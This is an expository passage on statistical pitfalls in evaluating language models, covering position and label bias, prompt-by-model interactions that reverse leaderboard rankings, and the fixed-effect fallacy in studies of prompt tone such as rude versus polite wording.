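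| Position of X | Label of X | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| First | B | ½ + d + b + l |
| First | C | ½ + d + b − l |
| Second | B | ½ + d − b + l |
| Second | C | ½ + d − b − l |

Each advantage appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so the average is ½ + d. For GPT-4 with lettered options, the rates above give b ≈ 0.04 and l ≈ 0.24.

Many evaluators swap only the contents and leave the labels in place. This produces the first and last rows of the table, whose average is also ½ + d, so two prompts are enough to cancel the combined bias. Separating the effect of position from the effect of the label takes a third. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, applies the same arithmetic to scores from side-by-side comparisons of two agents. Half the difference between the scores in the two orders is the stable difference between the agents, and half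 their sum is the effect of the order.

Brucks and Toubia combined all 32 prompts by taking the majority answer for each triplet. They report that the combined answer was Set 2 in 50.01% of cases for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1, and conclude that aggregation eliminates the bias. The algebra shows that this result was largely guaranteed, because the order and label terms cancel by design and d averages out to about zero when the sets are random. A model that always chose the first option would also score 50%.

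The 50.01% figure is probably the average over single calls, not the result of the majority vote. It matches 2,724 of the 5,447 individual answers. A majority vote on 180 triplets cannot produce it, because the next possible value above 50% is 50.56%, or 50.28% if ties count as halves. For the average over single calls, the cancellation follows directly from the table.

Brucks and Toubia recognise that a coin would also be unbiased, so they tested accuracy separately. They repeated the 32-prompt design with single words and compared GPT-4's answers with similarities from Word2Vec, an older method that represents words as lists of numbers based on the contexts in which they occur. Combining the prompts reduced bias and increased accuracy. The gain in accuracy is the more informative result, because it suggests that GPT-4's answers contained a real preference, d, which the vote helped to recover.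 Brucks and Toubia acknowledge that Word2Vec is only a rough standard, but its mistakes should lower the measured accuracy of both single and combined answers, so the improvement is more credible than the exact level. Where 32 prompts are too many, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

### When a model almost always picks the first option

A constant position advantage is only an approximation, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If a model already chooses X 95% of the time, putting X first can add at most five percentage points. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models position bias in LLM judges that compare two responses as a shift in the log-odds, which have no upper limit. A judge chooses X with probability σ(γx + β) when X comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here x is the quality of X minus that of the other response,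 γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its position bias.

When the responses are equally good, x is zero and the two probabilities average to ½, as before. But the average is now less sensitive to real differences in quality. Near equal quality, its sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the share of equal-quality pairs in which the judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second. The following table applies the formula to an option that would win 73.1% of the time without position bias (γx = 1).

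| First option chosen when both are equal | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 89.1% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 23.2% | 59.6% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 51.2% | 0.04 |

In the bottom row, the average is unbiased but nearly useless. Liu and colleagues found a judge like this in another team's dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response more than 99% of the time on pairs it had judged in both orders. A majority vote over the two orders would tie on almost every pair. A researcher who saw only the combined result might conclude that the responses were equally good, although the judge had chosen almost entirely by position.

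Liu and colleagues recommend estimating position bias as a separate term. On held-out data, the loss of sensitivity in 15 judges closely followed 1 − D². The estimated sensitivity of one of these judges, Llama-4-Scout, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the statistical model included position. The correction cannot recover information that the judgments never contained, however, and the DeepSeek judge's estimated sensitivity was still zero after the adjustment. Anyone who averages over orders should therefore also report how often the language model picked the first option, or how often its choice changed when the options were swapped.

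With a list of 20 options, an evaluator can put each option in each position but cannot test every order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) kept the positions and letters of the three plausible candidates and shuffled only the options that the model had practically ruled out. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, compared with 17.8% and 11.0% for a full shuffle. A fixed preference for certain positions or letters cannot explain these changes, since the candidates' positions and letters stayed the same. Rotating the options through the positions balances such a preference, but the effects of the surrounding options may not cancel.

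### Order and label bias in newer models

Brucks and Toubia doubted that newer models would solve the problem, partly because GPT-4 had a stronger order bias than GPT-3. The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging for questions with correct answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly without examples, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Two DeepSeek models were almost unaffected by position when they reasoned at length before answering.

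The prompt and language still affected the gap. Five examples raised it to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2's largest gap in English was 8.1 points, with five examples that included worked reasoning. On questions in Chinese, its gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. These figures come from a deliberately unbalanced test, whereas MMLU spreads the correct answers over the four positions. Much of the effect of preferring one letter therefore cancels out in the overall MMLU score.

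A model's average score can stay stable even when reordering the options changes many of its answers. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of MMLU questions and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer to 22.5% of them, but its accuracy varied little with the position of the correct answer (a standard deviation of 0.4 points). Llama-3.1-8B changed about 54% of its answers whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, although reasoning reduced the imbalance between positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. Counterbalancing removes this imbalance, but individual answers may still depend on the order of the options.

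Some of those changes might have happened even with the options in the same order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 1,700 difficult questions to six LLMs, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eight different option orders and eight times in the same order. Each option kept its label when it moved. GPT-6.1-sol gave more than one answer to 18% of the questions even when nothing changed. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with changed answers by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points.

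Most of the apparent sensitivity to order in these LLMs was therefore ordinary variation between runs. In contrast, reordering the options raised the share of changed answers by about 26 percentage points for Jev, a specialised model that assigns probabilities directly to the listed options. The LLMs used reasoning at a low setting, but they differ from Jev in so many other ways that the comparison does not show whether reasoning explains the difference.

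*Prism-1* (2026) separates the effects of letters and positions on two smaller models, as Brucks and Toubia did. Changing only the letters altered 9.1% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's. Moving the options while keeping their letters altered 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively. Position mattered more than labels for both models, so balancing only the labels would not be enough. GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern when the labels were letters.

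### Choices without a correct answer

Option order is a greater concern for the kind of question Brucks and Toubia asked. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two baby names, two numbers or two fictional cities, in both orders and with 50 paraphrases of the question. For names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option 82% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were close to even at 51%. For cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time. Its position bias depended on what it was choosing between, so an evaluator could not measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere.

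Which position Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured, and how strongly, depended on the task and prompt. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Among the 908 pairs that showed an effect of order, it chose the summary shown second both times in 794 pairs and the one shown first both times in one pair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used another set of comparisons and found the model's choices only 4.1 points away from an even split between positions.

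Some larger models were also biased. In Norman and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from an even split and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away. Repeating the same prompt would not necessarily have revealed the bias, since two of the most biased judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were also highly consistent from run to run.

The form of the question can reverse the bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects across several models, but GPT-5 mini leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view freely and 23.3 points towards the last when it had to answer yes or no. Blumer and colleagues found that commands such as "identify your preferred option" tended to produce a stronger bias towards the first option than other phrasings did. One of their paraphrases asked which item the model would "put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash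 overwhelmingly answered with the name that came first alphabetically. That paraphrase arguably no longer measured preference, which is a reason to read the variants before averaging their results.

Framing effects can be just as unstable. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) asked a model called Muse Glimmer to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one. In one wording of the question, saying that the cheap flight "costs only $200" made the model more likely to choose it, as a marketing researcher would expect. But across 1,024 equivalent wordings, adding "only" raised the probability of that choice in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Swapping the order of the flights would not have revealed this problem, because the effect of "only" depended on the rest of the sentence.

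## False differences between models

Evaluators normally give every model the same prompt, on the reasoning that whatever the prompt does to one score it does to all of them. This holds for only part of the prompt's effect. One can write the score of a model under a given prompt as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + noise

The model effect is how far the model's average over all prompts lies from the overall mean. The prompt effect is how much easier or harder the prompt makes the test for the models in general. The interaction is the extra help or harm that this prompt gives to this model, and the noise comes from the choice of items and from reruns. Subtracting model B's score from model A's under the same prompt gives:

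A's lead = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + noise

The interaction between model and prompt remains after the prompt effect cancels out. In the invented example below, two models answer the same 1,000 items under four equivalent prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead | Prompt effect | Interaction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 76 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | −5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
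| 3 | 81 | 74 | +7 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 79 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 77 | 77 | 0 | | |

The interaction for B has the same size but the opposite sign. With one run per prompt, these figures also contain some noise. The prompt effects are tiny, so someone who looked only at each prompt's average difficulty would conclude that the wording hardly matters.

An evaluator who uses prompt 3 sees A ahead by 7 points. The usual standard error of the difference is √(0.81 × 0.19/1000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1000), or about 1.9 points, so the lead is 3.8 standard errors. Random selection of items would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tries. But prompt 2 would put B ahead by 2.6 standard errors and prompt 4 would put B ahead by 2.1, both significant at the usual 5% level. Only prompt 1 would show no clear difference. With ten times as many items and the same percentages, all four leads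 would be significant.

Each test is a valid way to judge whether the lead would hold in a new sample of items under the same prompt, but not whether A knows more than B, because that claim also covers the other three prompts. The lead's standard deviation across prompts is 5.6 points, about three times what random sampling of items would produce.

An interaction reverses the order of two models only if it is larger than the difference in their model effects, so closely matched models are the most vulnerable to a reversal. A change in the gap alone is weaker evidence of a model-specific effect, because an equal shift in every model's log-odds of a correct answer can change the gap in accuracy but never the order. For example, if a better prompt raises every model's log-odds by 0.5, a model at 50% rises to 62% and one at 90% rises to only 94%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 31.

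### Reversals in the models of 2022 to 2024

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the ranking of models changes with prompt format. It tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points.

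They then found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the loser won by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, as in the invented example above.

Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the same formats work well on every model. When one format beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time across pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. Noise also pulls this figure towards 50% when two formats are about equally good. The cases where one format was significantly better than another on one model and significantly worse on a second are therefore better evidence that the effect of a format depends on the model.

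In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, checked them by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. Their main test covered 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and a smaller one covered four OpenAI models. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of the models. W is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking, and with this many paraphrases it is nearly the same as the average rank correlation between two of them. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. Each score came from only about 100 items, so noise accounts for part of the disagreement.

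A small change to a prompt can affect two models differently and even reverse their ranking. When the task was to write a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Another task tested two OpenAI models on choosing which of two words rhymes with a third. With a comma before the two candidates, text-davinci-003 scored 17% and text-davinci-002 scored 6%. With a dash instead, text-davinci-003 scored 60% and text-davinci-002 scored 73%.

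Those two prompts may not be quite equivalent, however. With the comma, a reader can take the question as a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three. That would explain why both models scored far below the 50% expected from blind guessing. Some of the most dramatic examples in this literature probably come from ambiguous questions, or from answers that the scoring program did not recognise, and are weak evidence of how well the models do the task.

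Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 open models, from the small phi-2 to Llama-2-70B, mostly on MMLU. They found that small changes to the order of the options, their labels or the scoring method moved models by up to eight places on the leaderboard. Putting every correct answer at A raised Llama-2-7B from 41.8% to 66.4%, and from last place to first, while its chat version fell from 46.4% to 30.8%. No evaluator would use that layout, but the result shows that one change can move the scores of two closely related models in opposite directions.

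Changes of wording affected the ranking much less. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instructions, and separately replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:". Each change left more than 90% of model pairs in the same order. Solved examples that were trivially easy or came from an unrelated subject did not change the ranking much either. These results are hard to reconcile with the instability that Mizrahi and colleagues found, but MMLU's 14,042 questions leave much less noise in a score than 100 items do, and both rewordings were very slight.

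### Brittlebench

Brittlebench is a more recent test of the same question. In the October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues applied 15 types of change to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. The changes form four groups: damaged words (such as typos, missing function words or extra spaces); padding with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt; added text, such as a persona; and paraphrases. The following table gives each model's average score without solved examples and the largest drop, in points, that any change in each group caused.

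| Model | Original score | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
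| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

("None" means that every paraphrase raised the score. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures understate what it can do.)

Damaged words lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. This is mostly a prompt effect, which cancels in comparisons between models under the same prompt. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21, which is mostly an interaction between prompt and model. Padding therefore distorts comparisons most, although damaged words lower scores most reliably.

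The 63% of changed rankings mentioned earlier comes from comparing the order of the six open-weight models, excluding the two commercial ones, on each test before and after each change. A ranking counts as changed if any two models swap places, even if they are only a fraction of a point apart. A ranking of six models has five neighbouring pairs, and if each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping, the ranking would change in 63% of cases.

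Averaging over the six tests makes the ranking much steadier. On the average scores without solved examples, only six of the 15 changes alter the order of the open-weight models, and each swaps a single neighbouring pair. Four of the six swap Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were originally 1.7 points apart. None of the six kinds of word damage alters the order. Any one of these prompts would rarely mislead a reader about which of these models is better overall, but would often do so about which is better on a single test.

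Some of the ranking changes counted in the 63% would have occurred without any change to the prompt. Running the original prompt several times would show how often the ranking changes by chance, but Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. They treat variation between runs as negligible for models set to answer almost deterministically, but acknowledge that their data cannot separate it from the effect of the prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, even the least disruptive changes to it altered the ranking on about half the tests. If those changes are barely different from no change, near-ties between models and chance could explain a large part of the 63%.

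Chance should affect all 15 types of change about equally, though, and their results differ a lot. Without solved examples, the average correlation between the rankings before and after the change was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for line breaks at the ends. So the interaction is probably real for padding, but less certain for the milder changes.

Typos and deleted words are doubtful tests of equivalence, as explained earlier. The default setting also gives each word a 50% chance of a typo and each character a 50% chance, which is far more than most hurried users would produce. These problems weaken the finding about falling scores more than the finding about rankings. The rank correlations for typos (0.82) and deleted function words (0.80) are close to the average of all 15 types, and even the three kinds of paraphrase, the fairest variants, gave only 0.84 to 0.89. Dropping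 the doubtful changes would therefore not make the rankings look much more stable.

The prompt changed the size of the gap between the two commercial models but not which one led. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 4.7 points on the original questions, by an average of 2.7 points with extra spaces between words, and by an average of 10.0 points when GPT-4o had rearranged the sentences. Both models kept their ranks under all 15 changes, but a statement such as "Opus is five points better" depends heavily on how the prompt is written.

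Rankings also changed on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where a model must write out a solution. Qwen3-32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8% with the original prompt, but Llama led by 49.2% to 20.5% with padding and by 65.6% to 53.7% with added text. The original scores are suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 93% in Verma's test. Much of this change may come from how the program extracted the answers.

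Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little with damaged questions. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, three kinds of word damage lowered its score by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

Prompt sensitivity also differs between kinds of model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models under pairs of templates that differed in details such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS". It measured how much the influence of particular combinations of words on the answer changed between templates. Larger models were less sensitive, as were models fine-tuned to follow instructions and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, for example, the template is therefore likely to add more variation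 to one model's results than to the other's. However, the changes measured inside the model often leave its answer the same, so they do not show how far the scores would move.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A well-known reversal appeared in the announcement of a major model. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the company's new models, presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. The makers of MMLU put that level at 89.8%. The report gives two results for each of the leading models:

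| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |

For the higher figure, Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, Google used the model's most likely answer without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate validation set.

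The more elaborate method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's. Averaged over the two methods, the models score almost the same, about 86.9% and 86.8%, so nearly all of each model's lead under one method comes from the interaction between model and prompting method. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference between the models under each method is only about 0.4 points. A significance test that ignored the prompting method would therefore have shown a clear advantage for either model, depending on which method was used.

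One method measures what a model can do with 32 attempts and a voting rule, while the other measures what it does with five examples and a single answer. The second is closer to what a user gets when asking for one answer per question. OpenAI reported the five-example figure for GPT-4 itself, but Google measured the 32-attempt figure through OpenAI's service in November 2023, so differences in software or in the version of GPT-4 may have contributed to the reversal. Google published all four numbers, so careful readers could see the reversal. The claim about human experts rested on the 32-attempt method alone, since the five-example score of 83.7% is well below the experts' 89.8%.

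### One prompt for all models, or a tuned prompt for each

If no prompt suits all models equally, an evaluator might tailor the prompt to each model. *The language of prompting* (2023), a study of how grammar and word choice affect results, found that prompts transfer poorly between models, and even between datasets for the same model. It warned against comparing several models on a single fixed prompt, and also against reporting only the best-case results.

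HELM, the Stanford suite, used one simple prompt to push developers towards models that anyone can use, without "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing a special prompt is a defect that a fair test should count. The argument is strong when the users are members of the public, but weaker for a company that can tune the one prompt it uses.

Mizrahi and colleagues likewise recommend using a model's score on its best paraphrase for a particular application and its average score over all paraphrases for presenting a new model. The choice matters a great deal in their data. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first among the 16 models with 74% on their best paraphrases, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all paraphrases.

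Tuning does not remove the interaction. In the four-prompt example, A would win by 81 to 79 after tuning, although the averages are equal.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested what tuning does to a real leaderboard. They ran six models on seven of HELM's tests, four of them medical, with five prompting methods:

- HELM's standard prompt, which asks for the answer directly
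- the same instruction in the template of DSPy, a program for building prompts
- the DSPy template with a request to reason step by step
- a search for the best set of up to three solved examples for each model
- a search over both examples and instructions for each model

The searches used training questions only, so no tuned prompt had seen the test. The most expensive search cost less than $10. Taking each model's best method raised its average by about six points and changed the ranking on five of the seven tests. The averages over all seven tests, in percent, tell a calmer story:

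| Model | HELM's prompt | Shared prompt with reasoning | Best method for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between first and last place shrinks from 23 points to 13. Nearly all of the gain in the average score comes from the request to reason, which every model received in the same words. Across all models and tests, this request raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the searches raised it only to 66.3%.

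This makes the study weaker evidence for tuning than it first appears. It mainly shows a flaw in the standard prompt. o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so it reasons before answering even without being told to, while the other five models were answering directly. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. When both were told to reason, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%. The 13-point lead arose because only o3 Mini had been reasoning, and a better shared prompt was enough to remove it.

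Several of the reported changes in rank are also too small to count as reversals. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points before tuning and trailed by 2.2 after it, but each score had a margin of error of about three points. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best method by its score on the test itself, which slightly favours models whose results vary more.

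One reversal is large and has none of these problems. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt. In the DSPy template, with the same instruction and no request to reason, GPT-4o led by 84.6% to 77.3%. Nobody had tuned either prompt for either model, so the reversal arose only because the change of template affected the two models differently.

Tuning can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, the search over examples and instructions used only 35 questions for training and 35 for choosing between candidate prompts. The resulting prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. The choice of optimizer can change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro by 75.3% to 68.7% after this search, but lost by 69.5% to 73.2% when Aali and colleagues tuned the prompts with GEPA instead.

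The most misleading comparison is between a tuned model and untuned ones. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, tuning raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4% to 78.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that nobody had tuned for the test, scores slightly lower on HELM's public leaderboard, at 78.4%.

For a public ranking, the evidence favours using several shared prompts, at least one of which lets every model reason, over searching for a separate prompt for each model. In this study, a shared request to reason gave almost all the benefit of tuning, and anyone can repeat it. Tuning may be more worthwhile for small models, since Qwen3 4B gained another 1.4 points from the searches, more than any other model. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, and each search ran only once, so these results provide little evidence of how much tuning would help models that reason by default.

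## False differences between experimental conditions

An evaluator who compares models can at least give them all the same prompts. A researcher who studies how a model reacts to something in the prompt cannot, because each condition is a different prompt. To test whether rudeness affects accuracy, for example, someone has to write a rude sentence. The score then reflects everything about the sentence, not only its rudeness. If each of two conditions has one sentence:

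observed difference = effect of the condition + difference between the two sentences' own effects + noise

Separating the first two terms takes several sentences per condition, which show how much scores vary among sentences that are equally rude.

Clark (1973) called this problem in language research the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a critique of claims about GPT-4's abilities, retells Clark's thought experiment. Two researchers want to know whether people take longer over nouns or verbs in some task. Each picks a few nouns and a few verbs at random and recruits participants. One finds that nouns take significantly longer, and the other finds that verbs do. Both results might replicate with new participants and the same words. They conflict only because each researcher drew a conclusion about all nouns and verbs from a small sample.

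Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion covers only the cases in the study, and random if those cases are a sample from a larger set. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, pointed out that psychologists who measure attitudes with pictures of particular Black and White people seldom allow for the fact that they could have used other pictures. Similarly, if a study of prompts makes a claim about rudeness in general, the rude sentence in its prompt is a sample of all such sentences, and one sentence cannot show how much they vary.

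### What a single wording costs

Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points across the sentences that could express a condition. This is a realistic size, since Messing's matched variants imply about 0.6 points and the formats that Sclar and colleagues tested imply roughly 2.4. If each condition uses k sentences, the choice of sentences alone gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of √(2²/k + 2²/k), which is 2.8 points with one sentence each and 1.0 with eight. With one sentence each, a 95% interval therefore extends at least 5.5 points to either side, however many questions the test contains.

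The usual significance test accounts only for the variation between questions. The table below shows how often such a test, at the 5% level, would give a significant result when the two conditions do not really differ, assuming 80% accuracy and the same 2-point standard deviation.

| Questions per condition | One sentence each | Eight sentences each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 9% |
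| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 74% | 40% |

Adding questions makes the false positives more common, because a large test can detect the real difference between two particular sentences, which the researcher then mistakes for a difference between the conditions. The table's figures are not unusual for this type of error. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that the error rate of tests of this kind could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

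The last column shows that using more sentences is not enough if the analysis does not account for them. Psychologists now usually use mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between stimuli alongside the effect of interest, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts in a re-evaluation of a mathematics benchmark. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the effect of a prompt's wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect one output per prompt may attribute ordinary variation between runs to the wording.

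### Rude and polite prompts

The best-known recent study of this kind is Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025). They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, and put each to ChatGPT-4o in five tones. Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily with rudeness:

| Tone | 2025 test | February 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
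| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The four-point range in 2025 amounts to two questions out of 50.

Each question had one prompt per tone. Dobariya and Kumar list two or three example prefixes for every tone except neutral, which had none, but they do not report how many prefixes they used or how they assigned them to questions. The prefixes also differ in more than tone. One rude prefix includes the advice to "try to focus", which a polite prompt could also include. Every prompt, including the very rude ones, began with a fixed instruction that contained the word "please".

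The significance tests treated each run as the unit of analysis. For each pair of tones, a paired t-test compared one tone's ten accuracy scores with the other's, and eight of the ten pairs differed significantly. This is evidence that the differences would recur if someone ran the same 250 prompts again under the same circumstances, but not that they would occur with other questions or other rude sentences. With questions as the unit, the best case for the hypothesis is that two questions changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, which gives p = 0.5 in a sign test.

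In this study, the small number of questions is probably a bigger problem than the small number of wordings. If each tone had three prefixes and the standard deviation among them was 2 points, the prefixes would add a standard error of 1.6 points to the difference between two tones, compared with at least 2.8 points from the questions.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and the trend disappeared. In 2025, neutral prompts had beaten very polite ones (p = 0.0024), but this time very polite prompts beat neutral ones (p = 0.023). The reversal resembles Clark's thought experiment, but the questions were the same both times, so a new sample of materials cannot explain it. Either OpenAI had changed the model it offered under the same name, or scores vary more from one occasion to another than ten runs show.

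A test based on reruns does not work for a model that always gives the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same answers on every run, and its accuracy on the 50 questions ranged from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones. Dobariya and Kumar call this sensitivity strong, but the gap is four questions. Even if the model did better with very rude prompts on those four and no other results changed, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125.

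They also tested 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, with two more tones, sycophantic and threatening. Some of the resulting differences in accuracy are far too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 60.5% with sycophantic prefixes and 70.9% with none, and the tests for this model used questions as the unit of analysis, so the effect of those prefixes on it is well established. A third study by the same researchers helps to determine whether flattery causes the effect.

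For *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) wrote one new prefix of 18 to 25 words for each tone, told the models to reason step by step, and turned off Gemini's hidden reasoning. The table gives each model's best and worst tone on 570 MMLU questions in the two studies.

| Model | Earlier prefixes: best | Worst | New prefixes: best | Worst |
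|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3 | Threatening, 79.3 | Rude, 89.0 | Neutral, 87.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4 | Threatening, 71.2 | Very rude, 87.0 | Polite, 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7 | Neutral, 89.4 | Neutral, 90.1 | Rude, 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0 | Sycophantic, 60.5 | Neutral, 88.3 | Rude, 85.3 |

No model had the same best or worst tone in both studies. Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in the earlier study, but in the later one its score with threats was half a point above neutral. A result for "threatening prompts" can therefore depend on details unrelated to threats. The comparison does not show how much of the change came from wording, because the instructions and settings changed along with the prefixes.

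The new prefixes also differ in more than tone. The rude one tells the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asks it to evaluate the question carefully. ChatGPT-4o wrote 223 tokens per answer with the rude prefix and 277 with the polite one. Kumar and Dobariya treat this as an effect of tone on cost, but the model may have written less with the rude prefix because it was told to. A polite request for brevity would have separated the two explanations. Testing eight rude prefixes would not have separated them if all eight had asked for brevity.

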